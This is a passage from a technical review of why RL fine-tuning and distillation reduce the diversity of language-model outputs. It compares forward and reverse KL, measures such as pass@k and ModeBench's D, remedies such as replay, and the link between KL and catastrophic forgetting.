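The restriction explains most of this loss, but not why the model ends up producing only one sequence. If the restricted model is always correct, each middle symbol can appear with only one outer symbol, so the model can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences. An always-correct model that keeps the reference model's proportions over a set $S$ of sequences has the objective $1+\beta\log q_0(S)$, which rises with every sequence added to $S$. A model that produces 000, 111 and 222 in those proportions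 therefore scores higher than one that produces only 000, at any $\beta$, so gradient ascent must have missed this better solution.

Dymetman reports the same kind of failure in a model without the restriction. The model could represent the target, but it collapsed when $\beta$ was small because the strong early pull towards correctness concentrated it on a few sequences before it could approach the filtered model. Starting training from a solution for a moderate $\beta$ reduced the collapse considerably.

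Dymetman instead recommends objectives that aim at the filtered model directly. Reverse KL can't do this, because it is infinite for any model that gives wrong answers some probability, as language models always do. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_*\,\|\,q)$, is finite and rewards covering all the correct answers. But the model family still limits the result, and in the three-symbol example the restricted model that minimises forward KL is right only 39% of the time. As in Minka's example of two linked variables treated as independent, a restricted model can cover the valid combinations or avoid the invalid ones, but not both.

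### Two diagnoses of the same formula

Dymetman uses the same formula for the target as GX-Chen and colleagues, and both find that equally rewarded answers keep their reference proportions, but they disagree about whether that is desirable. Dymetman considers the filtered model ideal because it is the closest distribution to the reference model that always gives correct answers, and sees the difficulty as reaching it. GX-Chen and colleagues consider the same distribution faulty when it gives a correct answer only 6% of the probability, so in Korbak's terms they object to the target rather than to the attempt to match it.

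Whether an answer that is rare under the reference model should stay rare depends partly on why it is rare. There is good reason to keep it rare if the cause is that it is awkward or hard to follow. But a scientist looking for new ideas may want to see an answer as often as the familiar one if it is rare only because few people have written about it.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is therefore to keep the divergence and change the reward, which helps only if training can approach the new target. Dymetman's is to change the divergence and keep the filtered model as the target, so a 15-to-1 imbalance would remain even if training matched that target exactly.

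The analyses also predict different effects of $\beta$ when all correct answers earn the same reward. If the model is flexible and training reaches the optimum, the ratio between correct answers should be the same at every $\beta$. If the model is too restricted or training stalls, a smaller $\beta$ should make the model drop more correct answers. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning copies of one model at several values of $\beta$, on questions with a known set of correct answers, and comparing the proportions of those answers with the proportions in the reference model.

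## Loss of diversity in fine-tuned language models: measurements and rival causes

Fine-tuned language models often give less varied answers than the models they started from. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Kirk and colleagues among the evidence that alignment training concentrates probability on a few preferred responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes Doshi and Hauser's finding that stories people write with AI help can be rated higher individually but be more alike.

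Researchers have proposed several causes of the loss of diversity: the direction of the KL divergence, a target distribution that is already narrow, a training process that reinforces whichever answer is most likely, and raters who prefer familiar text. Knowing exactly what each experiment measured helps tell these causes apart.

### Solving a problem at least once

Many studies use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. In 2025 Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. According to the summary in *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the fine-tuned models solved more problems on a single attempt, but with many attempts they often did no better than their starting models, or did worse.

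Suppose a test has two problems, and the starting model solves each of them in 10% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@32 is 97%. If the fine-tuned model always solves one problem and never the other, both scores are 50%. A fall in pass@k therefore shows that success has become concentrated on fewer problems, but it doesn't measure how many different correct answers the model gives to any one problem.

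The fall also does not occur on every test. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) compared a model before and after RLVR on six mathematics tests. Pass@32 fell from 87.5% to 76.7% on one set of competition problems, but rose from 47.4% to 49.1% on another test.

### Counting different correct answers

d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench to measure variety among correct answers directly. For each answer, a program determines whether it is correct and which solution it represents, so a change of wording doesn't count as a new solution.

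| Task | What counts as a different solution | Average known solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Colour a graph so that linked points differ | A different colouring | 6.3 |
| Combine given numbers to reach a target | A different calculation, ignoring order | 4.5 |
| Write a short Python function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | A different list of divisors | 229 |
| Choose steps that solve an equation | A different series of equations | 5 |
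| Choose ingredients that meet nutritional limits | A different set of ingredients | 18 |

These figures are for the easiest of five levels. The main measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem represent different solutions. If $s_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$, this chance is

$$D=1-\sum_c s_c^2$$

An even split between two solutions gives $D=0.5$. The earlier reference model, whose two correct answers had probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02, has $D=0.12$.

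Counting the distinct correct answers in a sample would measure accuracy as well as variety. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions. Eight attempts yield 0.67 distinct correct solutions on average. A model that is always right but uses one of the two solutions 95% of the time yields 1.34, although its $D$ is only 0.095.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on each task with three reinforcement learning algorithms: GRPO, a variant called Dr.GRPO, and MaxRL, which gives more weight to successes when they are rare. Each combination had five runs. On held-out problems, $D$ fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. In the Python task, the starting model solved 73 of 128 problems in more than one way, but after training with Dr.GRPO the number was as low as 22.

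They also tested seven leading models offered as online services, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models were nearly always right but often repeated the same solutions. Averaged over the tasks and levels where all seven could be compared, their variety was equivalent to between 1.17 and 1.47 equally common solutions. On the third level of the graph task, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. If the model had used every colouring equally often, about 19% of pairs would have been identical.

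More attempts yielded few additional solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered each of 480 problems 512 times. In the Python task, it found an average of one to four solutions per problem, out of several hundred. Doubling the attempts from 256 to 512 added about 0.2 colourings per graph problem and fewer than 0.1 Python solutions at the two harder levels.

Some of this repetition came from the wording of the request. The equation task included hints about the order of steps, and when d'Aliberti and colleagues removed these hints, GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost one more solution per problem. Different models also repeated different answers. For all 21 possible pairs of models, four responses from each model covered more solutions than the average for eight responses from either model alone.

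### The ratio test

When correct answers receive equal rewards, the exact optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning keeps them in the same proportions as the reference model at any positive penalty strength $\beta$, so $D$ should not change. A fall in $D$ must then have a cause other than the exact optimum, which helps separate the proposed causes.

GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of responses, so it doesn't directly maximise $P$, the probability of a correct answer. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that for 0-or-1 rewards this amounts to maximising $2\arcsin\sqrt P$. The ratio test still works, because for any given $P$ the KL penalty is smallest when the correct answers keep the same proportions to one another as in the reference model.

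Yao and colleagues also note that GRPO usually computes the penalty separately at each token, ignoring how an early token affects later penalties, which matters for long answers. Suppose two opening steps are equally common in the reference model, but 90% of continuations are correct after one and only 10% after the other. The exact optimum keeps correct answers from the two openings in the ratio 9 to 1. Under the token-by-token penalty, training can make nearly every continuation correct after either opening. Almost nothing then favours one opening over the other, so the ratio settles near 1 to 1. The way the penalty is computed can therefore change the proportions of correct answers.

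Without a penalty, the objective neither requires narrowing nor prevents it, so the training process determines the result.

The test requires equal rewards, or a correction for unequal ones, and the proportions of the different answers before and after training. Few experiments report all of this. For commercial models, outsiders know neither the rewards nor the starting proportions, so they can't use the test to identify the cause of the repetition in GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. GX-Chen and colleagues' task of choosing between the numbers 1 and 2 meets the conditions, and in most runs the answers became far more concentrated on one number than the reference model's were.

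For ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with Dr.GRPO, using six values of the penalty weight $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.3. On average across the three tasks where the starting model's variety could be measured, a larger $\beta$ preserved more variety but reduced pass@8. On the ingredients task, the variety measure $D$ was 0.91 before training, 0.93 after training with $\beta=0.3$, and zero after training without a penalty.

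The narrowing at small $\beta$ therefore came from something other than the exact optimum. However, a strong penalty may have preserved variety partly because training stopped before the model had moved far from its starting point. $D$ also summarises all the proportions in one number, so it would not change if two answers swapped proportions.

### How an early lead grows

The leading explanation for such narrowing is that the training process reinforces whichever correct answer is already ahead. Suppose a model has a separate score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of $P$ with respect to the score of a correct answer $c$ is

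$$q(c)\,(1-P)$$

where $q(c)$ is that answer's current probability. In the example with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.02, the score of the more common answer rises 15 times as fast. If all wrong answers count as one outcome, the ratio between the two correct answers grows from 15 to about 200 by the time accuracy reaches 99%. To preserve the ratio, both scores would have to rise by the same amount.

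d'Aliberti and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all dynamic and credit earlier papers, including *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, with the formal analysis. If one correct answer starts ahead of all the others, its share of the correct answers approaches 100%, even though the reward doesn't favour it.

If two answers start with equal probability, the average update keeps them equal. Chance can still separate them, because each update uses only a few responses. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a model with 300 possible responses, of which 40 were correct, in two groups of 20. The groups began with equal probability and earned equal rewards. With 8, 16 or 32 sampled responses per update, their probabilities drifted apart, generally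 further with fewer samples. Without sampling noise, they stayed equal. This is the clearest application of the ratio test, because the simulation gives every probability exactly.

Once an answer becomes rare, training has little chance to reinforce it. An answer with probability 0.001 appears in 1.6% of sets of 16 responses. Li, Galhotra and Cardie ran 900 further simulations with a KL penalty, some with groups of unequal size. In 92% of them, one group of correct responses fell below an average of one sample per update within 1,000 steps. Only 2.6% of those groups rose back above that level during the next 200 steps. Others might have recovered later, since 200 steps is a short time for a weak penalty to act.

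*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) analyzes a simplified model with several equally good answers. It proves that training with GRPO or the older REINFORCE algorithm, without a KL penalty, ends with all the probability on one answer if the updates are small enough. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also finds that variety keeps falling without a KL penalty. In its analysis, a penalty preserves some of the starting model's variety but lowers accuracy on the training problems.

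Larger groups reduce sampling noise but hardly change the direction of the average update. They should therefore help preserve diversity if noise causes the loss of diversity, but make little difference if the cause is the growth of an early lead. In ModeBench, $D$ was 0.004 with a group size of 16 and 0.008 with a group size of 24, close to zero in both cases. This fits the growth of an early lead better, although a 50% increase in group size is too small to rule out noise.

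### Reverse KL as the cause

Li, Zhou and colleagues instead attribute the loss of diversity to reverse KL. They argue that because it is mode-seeking, it pushes a model towards a single highly probable solution. In their experiments, models trained with a reverse KL penalty produced one style of solution, while models trained with a forward KL penalty produced several. Models trained with the reverse penalty or with no penalty could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training.

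Two results count against this explanation. Li, Zhou and colleagues themselves found that pass@k fell without any KL penalty, so the penalty can't be necessary for the loss of diversity. In ModeBench, adding a KL penalty preserved variety. Those runs may have accidentally applied the forward penalty by using the popular low-variance estimate, but neither the forward nor the reverse penalty's optimum requires a model to lose variety among equally rewarded answers.

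The direction of the penalty can still affect how strongly it protects a rare answer. Suppose an answer's probability has fallen from 0.02 in the reference model to 0.0001 in the model being trained, which now gives the more common correct answer almost every time. The forward penalty's gradient on the rare answer's score is then about 30 times as strong as the reverse penalty's. A forward penalty could therefore keep the model from losing rare answers during training when neither penalty's optimum requires losing them.

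DPH-RL, the method that Li, Zhou and colleagues propose, changes which problems the KL penalty applies to as well as its direction. Before training, it samples answers from the starting model and separates the problems that the model solves almost perfectly from the rest. On the harder problems, it trains for reward with no KL penalty. On the easy ones, it drops the reward and uses a divergence such as forward KL to keep the model close to its old behaviour. The forward KL version does this through ordinary maximum likelihood training on stored correct answers from the starting model.

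An improvement over GRPO could therefore come from the forward direction, from rehearsing stored answers or from removing the penalty on hard problems. To isolate the effect of direction, researchers would have to apply both penalties to the same problems and change nothing else. The benefit also varies. Li, Galhotra and Cardie trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on mathematics problems and tested it on six benchmarks. Average pass@8 was 45.1% with DPH-RL, 45.4% with GRPO and 44.2% before training.

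In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument for a method called DMPO. They note that maximising reward alone is the limit of a reverse KL objective whose target concentrates on the highest-reward response. But with 0-or-1 rewards, many responses tie for highest, so this limit doesn't select one of them.

DMPO approximates forward KL within each group of sampled responses. It computes a target share for each response, proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\alpha$ is a constant. It then penalises the squared difference between the target share and the model's share, computed from the average log probability per token. Responses with equal rewards have equal target shares, however rare they were in the starting model. DMPO therefore changes the target as well as the divergence. Because the responses still come from the current model,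 the loss does not directly raise the probability of a solution that the model no longer produces.

The main test used problems such as finding a short route through many cities, with higher rewards for better solutions. DMPO's average quality score was 43.9% on written problems, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems with images, compared with 38.4% for GRPO. These scores don't measure how varied the solutions were, and the models trained with DMPO had lower entropy than those trained with GRPO. When Li, Li and colleagues replaced the squared difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the score on problems with images was 38.6%, almost the same as GRPO's. The gain depended on the form of the loss, so a general tendency to cover modes is not enough to explain it.

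*TMPO* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a related method for image generators, also matches the model's shares within a group to shares based on reward. In a small demonstration, GRPO collapsed to one cluster of rewarded outputs even with a KL penalty, while TMPO covered all the clusters. But TMPO changes both the target and the updates, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of KL direction either.

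### Raters who prefer familiar text

When people rather than programs judge the answers, the rewards can favour common responses. Zhang and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2025 and called it *typicality bias*. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, raters tend to prefer responses that are more likely under a base model, even when the responses are equally correct. Even a reward model that estimates these preferences perfectly will therefore learn the bias.

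The formula for the target shows the effect. If the reward contains a term $a\log q_0(y)$, where $q_0$ is the reference model, the target is proportional to

$$q_0(y)^{1+a/\beta}\,e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

where $u(y)$ is the rest of the reward. With $a=\beta$, a 15-to-1 ratio between two equally useful answers becomes 225 to 1. This is the reverse of an entropy bonus, which flattens the reference distribution.

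Typicality bias is thus one way a target can be narrow before training begins. If it is present, a model could lose variety even when training reaches the exact optimum. To apply the ratio test here, researchers would first have to subtract the effect of the reward difference divided by $\beta$, and only the remaining narrowing would need another cause.

The bias can't explain the diversity lost during training on ModeBench, where a program gave every correct answer the same reward. It could explain some of the repetition in commercial models, which developers also train on human preferences, but the ModeBench results don't separate the effects of those models' training stages.

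Zhang and colleagues also proposed a remedy that requires no training, *Verbalized Sampling*. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks the model for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and a program then draws one according to those probabilities. If this produces more variety, the model must still be able to generate the alternatives.

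When a model writes a list, it can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them, whatever made it prefer one answer in the first place. The extra answers in a list therefore don't show that typicality bias had suppressed them. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) supports this simpler explanation. It compared requests for up to 100 answers, with and without probabilities, on simple questions that have many answers. Coverage was 92.8% without probabilities and 87.2% with them for GPT-4o, and 92.4% without and 93.8% with them for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Most of the benefit in this test seems to come from asking for a list.

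### What replay reveals

If variety disappears because training stops sampling rare answers, storing those answers should help preserve it. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this with *replay*. Whenever a model found a new correct solution to a training problem, the program saved one example of it, up to 16 per problem. Training then regularly raised the probability of the saved examples, weighting each problem's solutions equally.

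With $k$ saved solutions, replay raises the score of a solution $c$ in proportion to $1/k-q(c)$, where $q(c)$ is the solution's probability. As the solution becomes rare, this push stays close to $1/k$, while the usual update shrinks towards zero. In a simplified model with a fixed set of saved solutions, d'Aliberti and colleagues proved that none of them can vanish.

The table shows averages over the five tasks for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Replay has a range because its results differed slightly between comparisons.

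| Training | Pass@8 | Chance that two correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 0.44 | 0.004 |
| Dr.GRPO, 50% longer | 0.43 | 0.013 |
| Dr.GRPO, 24 responses per group instead of 16 | 0.44 | 0.008 |
| Replay of one saved solution per problem | 0.71 | 0.218 |
| Replay of all saved solutions | 0.75–0.80 | 0.37–0.38 |

Replay greatly increased variety, but a version that saved only one solution per problem produced 58% of the gain. That version can't balance several solutions to the same problem, so protecting rare solutions is not the only reason replay works.

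Another likely reason is that most groups of responses gave ordinary training no reward signal. Dr.GRPO compares the responses in a group, so it makes no reward-based update when they are all right or all wrong. On average, only 16% of groups contained both right and wrong responses, and in the Python task fewer than 2% did. A saved solution provides a useful update in the other groups too. Better training settings for Dr.GRPO narrowed the gap only slightly. The tuned versions reached $D$ values of 0.05 on the graph task and 0.09 on the ingredients task, far below replay.

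The mathematics tests give another reason not to infer the cause from the remedy. Their answer keys count all correct derivations as one solution, so replay could save only one example per problem. Replay still raised pass@32 on the competition problems from 76.7% to 85.0%, close to the starting model's 87.5%. MaxRL also reached 85.0%, without replay.

To isolate the balancing more directly, d'Aliberti and colleagues weighted the saved solutions either equally or by how often the model had recently found them. Equal weights produced 0.32 more distinct solutions per problem in eight attempts, with almost no difference in pass@8. This supports the idea that how often solutions are reinforced affects variety. It doesn't show how much of the original loss of diversity came from that frequency, because equal weights would also spread out a distribution that had been narrow from the start.

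Replay also resembles the forward KL remedies, because raising the average log probability of the saved solutions is the same as minimising forward KL from the uniform distribution over them. Its success is therefore compatible with the view that the direction of KL matters, but replay also changes the target and brings back answers the current model might never sample.

Li, Galhotra and Cardie's method, TAR, aims to preserve the starting model's varied correct answers rather than make all solutions equally common. It saves a set of these answers and replays one only when the current model assigns it a lower probability than the starting model did. On the six mathematics benchmarks, TAR raised average pass@8 for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 46.9%, 1.5 percentage points above GRPO, with almost the same pass@1.

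Adjusting the rewards can also help, but usually only for answers the model still produces. GAPO, which rewards correct answers according to how common their solution is within a group, raised $D$ by an average of 0.225 over Dr.GRPO in the ModeBench tests. The gain was 0.65 on the ingredients task, where the starting model's answers were already varied. Like GX-Chen and colleagues' reward adjustment, GAPO can counteract an answer's early lead even when the original objective did not favor that answer.

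### When less variety is acceptable

A narrower distribution can be an improvement. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that the output of some models is more varied than the data they should imitate, and that supervised fine-tuning can bring them closer to the data by reducing this variety.

The measured gain from replay also depends on which solutions count as different. In the Python task, a function could return either member of a pair of factors, such as 2 or 9 for the number 18. When d'Aliberti and colleagues counted the two as the same solution, replay's gain at the second level fell from 0.43 to 0.08 extra solutions in eight attempts.

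They also tested whether extra solutions were useful when circumstances changed. They took four correct answers to each problem, removed an option such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any answer still worked. Replay raised the chance that at least one did by 20 percentage points on the graph task and 10 on the ingredients task, but by only 0.1 on the equation task. Having several solutions matters less to a user who needs one correct value of $x$ than to a cook who has run out of almonds and needs another recipe.

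## Distillation and forgetting as tests of the two directions of KL

In the fine-tuning experiments, most remedies changed the target or the training data along with the direction of KL. Distillation makes it easier to test the direction separately. It trains a small *student* model to copy a larger *teacher*, and because the teacher's probability for every possible next token is available, researchers can minimise either direction of KL to the same target.

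### Two losses and three sources of text

Let $p$ be the teacher's next-token distribution and $q$ the student's. The loss compares them at each position in a text, using either forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, or reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, and sums the results. In *off-policy* distillation, the text comes from a fixed dataset or from the teacher, while in *on-policy* distillation, the student generates it.

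For whole texts, the direction of KL determines the source. Forward KL, as in maximum likelihood, averages the next-token comparisons over text from the target, which here is the teacher. Reverse KL averages them over the student's own text:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim q}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid y_{<t}))\bigr]$$

A loss computed token by token can combine either direction of KL with either source of text. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* that even training with reverse KL on student-written text usually doesn't optimize the loss over the whole text. Training treats the sampled text as fixed, so the gradient leaves out how changing an early token would change what the student writes next.

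### The case for reverse KL

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued in *MiniLLM* that reverse KL suits language models better than forward KL. They reasoned that a teacher's distribution over open-ended answers has more modes than a small student can express, so forward KL would make the student produce text that the teacher almost never would. Reverse KL would let the student concentrate on the main modes. They illustrated this by fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture.

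Gu and colleagues reward the student for text with a high sum of $\log(p/q)$ over its tokens. This sum favours short texts, and students began to return empty responses, so they added a correction for length. Small students also produced degenerate texts, such as repeated phrases, to which the teacher assigned high probability. To suppress these, Gu and colleagues sampled each token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student.

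The resulting students beat those trained by standard distillation on five sets of instructions, with a negligible loss of diversity. But the method changed the direction of KL, the source of text and several training details at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped. The small loss of diversity suggests that the students hadn't dropped many modes.

### Head first or tail first

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, replied that the Gaussian picture doesn't apply, because a language model can give every token its own probability. They proved that if the student has a separate score for each token, the gradient of either loss vanishes only when the student matches the teacher. In small simulations, students trained with either loss matched the teacher's distribution, whatever its shape,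 within 200 passes through the data. They concluded that distilling language models produces neither mean-seeking nor mode-seeking behaviour.

They did find that, early in training, forward KL first fitted the *head* of the distribution, the tokens to which the teacher assigns the highest probability, while reverse KL first fitted the *tail*. To see why from the gradients, suppose a student starts with a probability of 0.25 on each of four tokens.

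| Teacher's probability | Push on the score, forward KL | Push on the score, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | up 0.65 | up 0.86 |
| 0.09 | down 0.16 | up 0.28 |
| 0.009 | down 0.24 | down 0.29 |
| 0.001 | down 0.25 | down 0.84 |

Forward KL pushes the two rarest tokens down almost equally, although one is nine times as probable as the other. Reverse KL pushes the rarest down nearly three times as hard but briefly pushes the second token the wrong way. This pattern depends on the starting point, because reverse KL barely raises a token that the student gives almost no probability.

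Wu and colleagues then distilled real models on about 14,000 instructions. The students were a GPT-2 model with 120 million parameters, trained for 20 passes, and TinyLLaMA, with 1.1 billion, trained for 10. The table gives Rouge-L, a score out of 100 for overlap with reference answers, on three test sets.

| Training loss | GPT-2: Dolly | GPT-2: S-NI | GPT-2: UnNI | TinyLLaMA: Dolly | TinyLLaMA: S-NI | TinyLLaMA: UnNI |
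|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 23.5 | 16.6 | 19.3 | 22.2 | 28.1 | 26.9 |
| Reverse KL | 22.6 | 17.9 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 27.9 |
| Half of each | 23.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.5 |
| Adaptive mixture | 23.9 | 19.2 | 22.0 | 24.4 | 31.4 | 31.1 |
| (Teacher) | 27.0 | 27.3 | 31.6 | 26.7 | 32.8 | 34.6 |

Reverse KL scored higher than forward KL in five of the six columns, but by less than two points. The adaptive mixture did best in every column. It gives forward KL more weight when the student's errors lie mostly in the head, meaning the most likely tokens that together hold half the teacher's probability. Reversing its weights made the GPT-2 student worse on all three sets, which supports the claim about heads and tails. When GPT-4 rated the diversity of TinyLLaMA's answers out of 10, reverse KL scored 5.30 and forward KL 5.23, so reverse KL showed no sign of mode collapse.

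However, the proof has little bearing on these students, because they hadn't matched their teachers. The GPT-2 student trailed its teacher by about 12 points on UnNI under either loss. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) raises this objection, arguing that small students rarely have the capacity or the training to reach the shared optimum.

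### Students that can't match the teacher

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, propose a better small example than the Gaussian. Their student can produce any distribution over 64 tokens, but it shares one weight matrix across all contexts. With few contexts, it can match the teacher in all of them, and the direction of KL makes almost no difference. With too many to match, forward KL gives the student a higher entropy than the teacher, while reverse KL usually gives it a lower one. If the number of contexts grows too large or the teacher's choices are too varied, reverse KL also raises the entropy.

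For forward KL, the size of the rise is exact. The student turns scores $z$ into probabilities, so $\log q(y)=z_y-\log Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. At an optimum, multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above 1 can't improve the loss, which requires the average score to be the same under the teacher and the student. It follows that $\mathbb{E}_p[-\log q]=\mathbb{E}_q[-\log q]$. The left side is the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL and the right side is the student's entropy, so, averaged over contexts,

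$$H(q)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Ordinary language-model training also minimises forward KL, with the source of the training text as an implicit teacher. Zucchet and Linderman checked the prediction on OLMo 2, a family of open models. On the data each model had last been trained on, its entropy closely matched its log loss. Log loss is the source's entropy plus the KL, so a model that has converged under maximum likelihood, with entropy equal to its log loss, is on average more uncertain than the source by exactly the KL that remains.

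### Direction and source of text tested separately

A student trained on-policy with reverse KL could lose entropy because of the loss or because it trains on its own text. Zucchet and Linderman tested both directions of KL on mathematics problems, with and without student-written text. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whoever wrote the text. Student-written text raised entropy slightly, an effect a third to half as large as that of the KL direction. Each combination had only one run, but the pattern held for three teachers.

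Piskorz and colleagues ran a similar comparison with three runs per combination. They distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into students with 1 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. Forward KL reached 71–73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. On the arithmetic task, forward KL did better when the student had ten attempts, even where the two directions were about equally accurate on one attempt. But on a harder version of that task, student-written text raised accuracy by 10–15% under both directions.

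One of their experiments shows something close to textbook mode-seeking in a flexible model. They told the teacher to reason in Spanish and distilled it into a student that reasoned in English. The student kept reasoning in English when it trained with reverse KL on its own text, but switched almost completely to Spanish under the other three combinations of KL direction and text source. This is probably because the teacher still assigns reasonable probability to English after an English opening. The student can then match the teacher in English, and reverse KL hardly penalises the missing Spanish.

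Researchers disagree about which direction gives better accuracy. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) reports higher average accuracy for reverse KL, but also a collapse in entropy and weaker results over many attempts. A mixture weighted towards forward KL kept most of the accuracy and more of the entropy. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, find that reverse KL performs better at temperature 1, but forward KL performs better when a higher temperature flattens the distributions during training. Many comparisons that favoured reverse KL omitted this setting.

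The implementation can also obscure which direction of KL is being minimized. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares forward and reverse KL on the same student-written text and finds higher scores and entropy for forward KL. But it implements reverse KL by directly differentiating the low-variance estimate that Tang and Munos warned about, so the comparison may be between two versions of forward KL.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

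A second test concerns *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old skills when a model learns a new one. Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL, which is mode-covering, so it should preserve old skills. Reinforcement learning corresponds to reverse KL, so it should cause more forgetting.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the opposite. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured accuracy on the others. Supervised fine-tuning used correct answers from a larger model, and reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points.

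| New task | Gain, supervised | Gain, GRPO | Loss on other tasks, supervised | Loss on other tasks, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 14.6 | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic | 25.5 | 60.4 | 36.4 | −0.5 |

To explain this, Chen and colleagues simulated a target with two modes, an old one for existing skills with 75% of the probability and a new one for the task. They first used a single Gaussian, which started at the old mode and had to leave it to learn the new one. By the time it had done so, its overlap with the old mode had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, so the model forgot less under forward KL, as the usual intuition predicts. They then used two Gaussians, one near the old mode and one spare. Reverse KL moved the spare to the new mode and barely changed the other. Forward KL stretched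 the spare and took probability from the old mode, reducing the overlap with the old mode by 0.12.

The forward run used a learning rate 15 times that of the reverse run. At the lower rate, the forward run forgot little but did not learn the new mode within 1,000 steps. Reverse KL also began to forget when the spare started further from its destination.

### The two objectives had different targets

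The simulation changes more than the direction of KL. The forward run sees examples only from the new mode, while the reverse objective has a target that includes the old one. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, show how much this matters. If the modes don't overlap and the model gives the old mode a share $w$ of its probability, the forward KL from the new examples is

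$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q)=\log\frac{1}{1-w}+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_{\text{new}})$$

where $q_{\text{new}}$ is the model's distribution within the new mode. The first term is smallest at $w=0$, so the optimum abandons the old mode however well the model had learned it. Reverse KL to a target with 75% on the old mode has its optimum at $w=0.75$. But so does forward KL to that target, and reverse KL to the new examples alone is infinite unless $w=0$. The target therefore decides whether the optimum keeps the old mode, and the direction makes no difference. Mixing 10% old examples into the supervised data would move its optimum to $w=0.1$.

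The two-mode model also leaves out an important part of forgetting. It puts both skills in one distribution, whereas a language model uses them on different prompts. A loss on chemistry questions doesn't measure how the language model writes code, so the optimum of that loss doesn't determine coding skill. Whether the model keeps that skill depends on how changes to the shared weights affect its outputs on coding prompts.

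### Training on the model's own samples

A rival explanation is that reinforcement learning preserves skills because the model trains on its own current answers. Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's KL penalty and found similarly little forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data and trained on the correct ones.

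Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that such training keeps the model close to its starting point. Training on demonstrations can move it much further. In the earlier question with two correct answers, a model that always gives the rarer one is more than three times as far in KL from the reference model as the closest model that is always correct.

They tested this with a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, where any label of the right parity counted as correct. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. The KL from the original network to the fine-tuned one, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both supervised training and reinforcement learning. In language models, the same measure explained 71%. When they trained the digit network on the correct labels closest to the original network's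 predictions, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is strong evidence that supervised training need not cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning if its target is close to the original model.

Other tests find a weaker link between KL and forgetting. The correlation was only 0.52 in Chen and colleagues' experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) finds a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, with only six observations for each combination of model and task.

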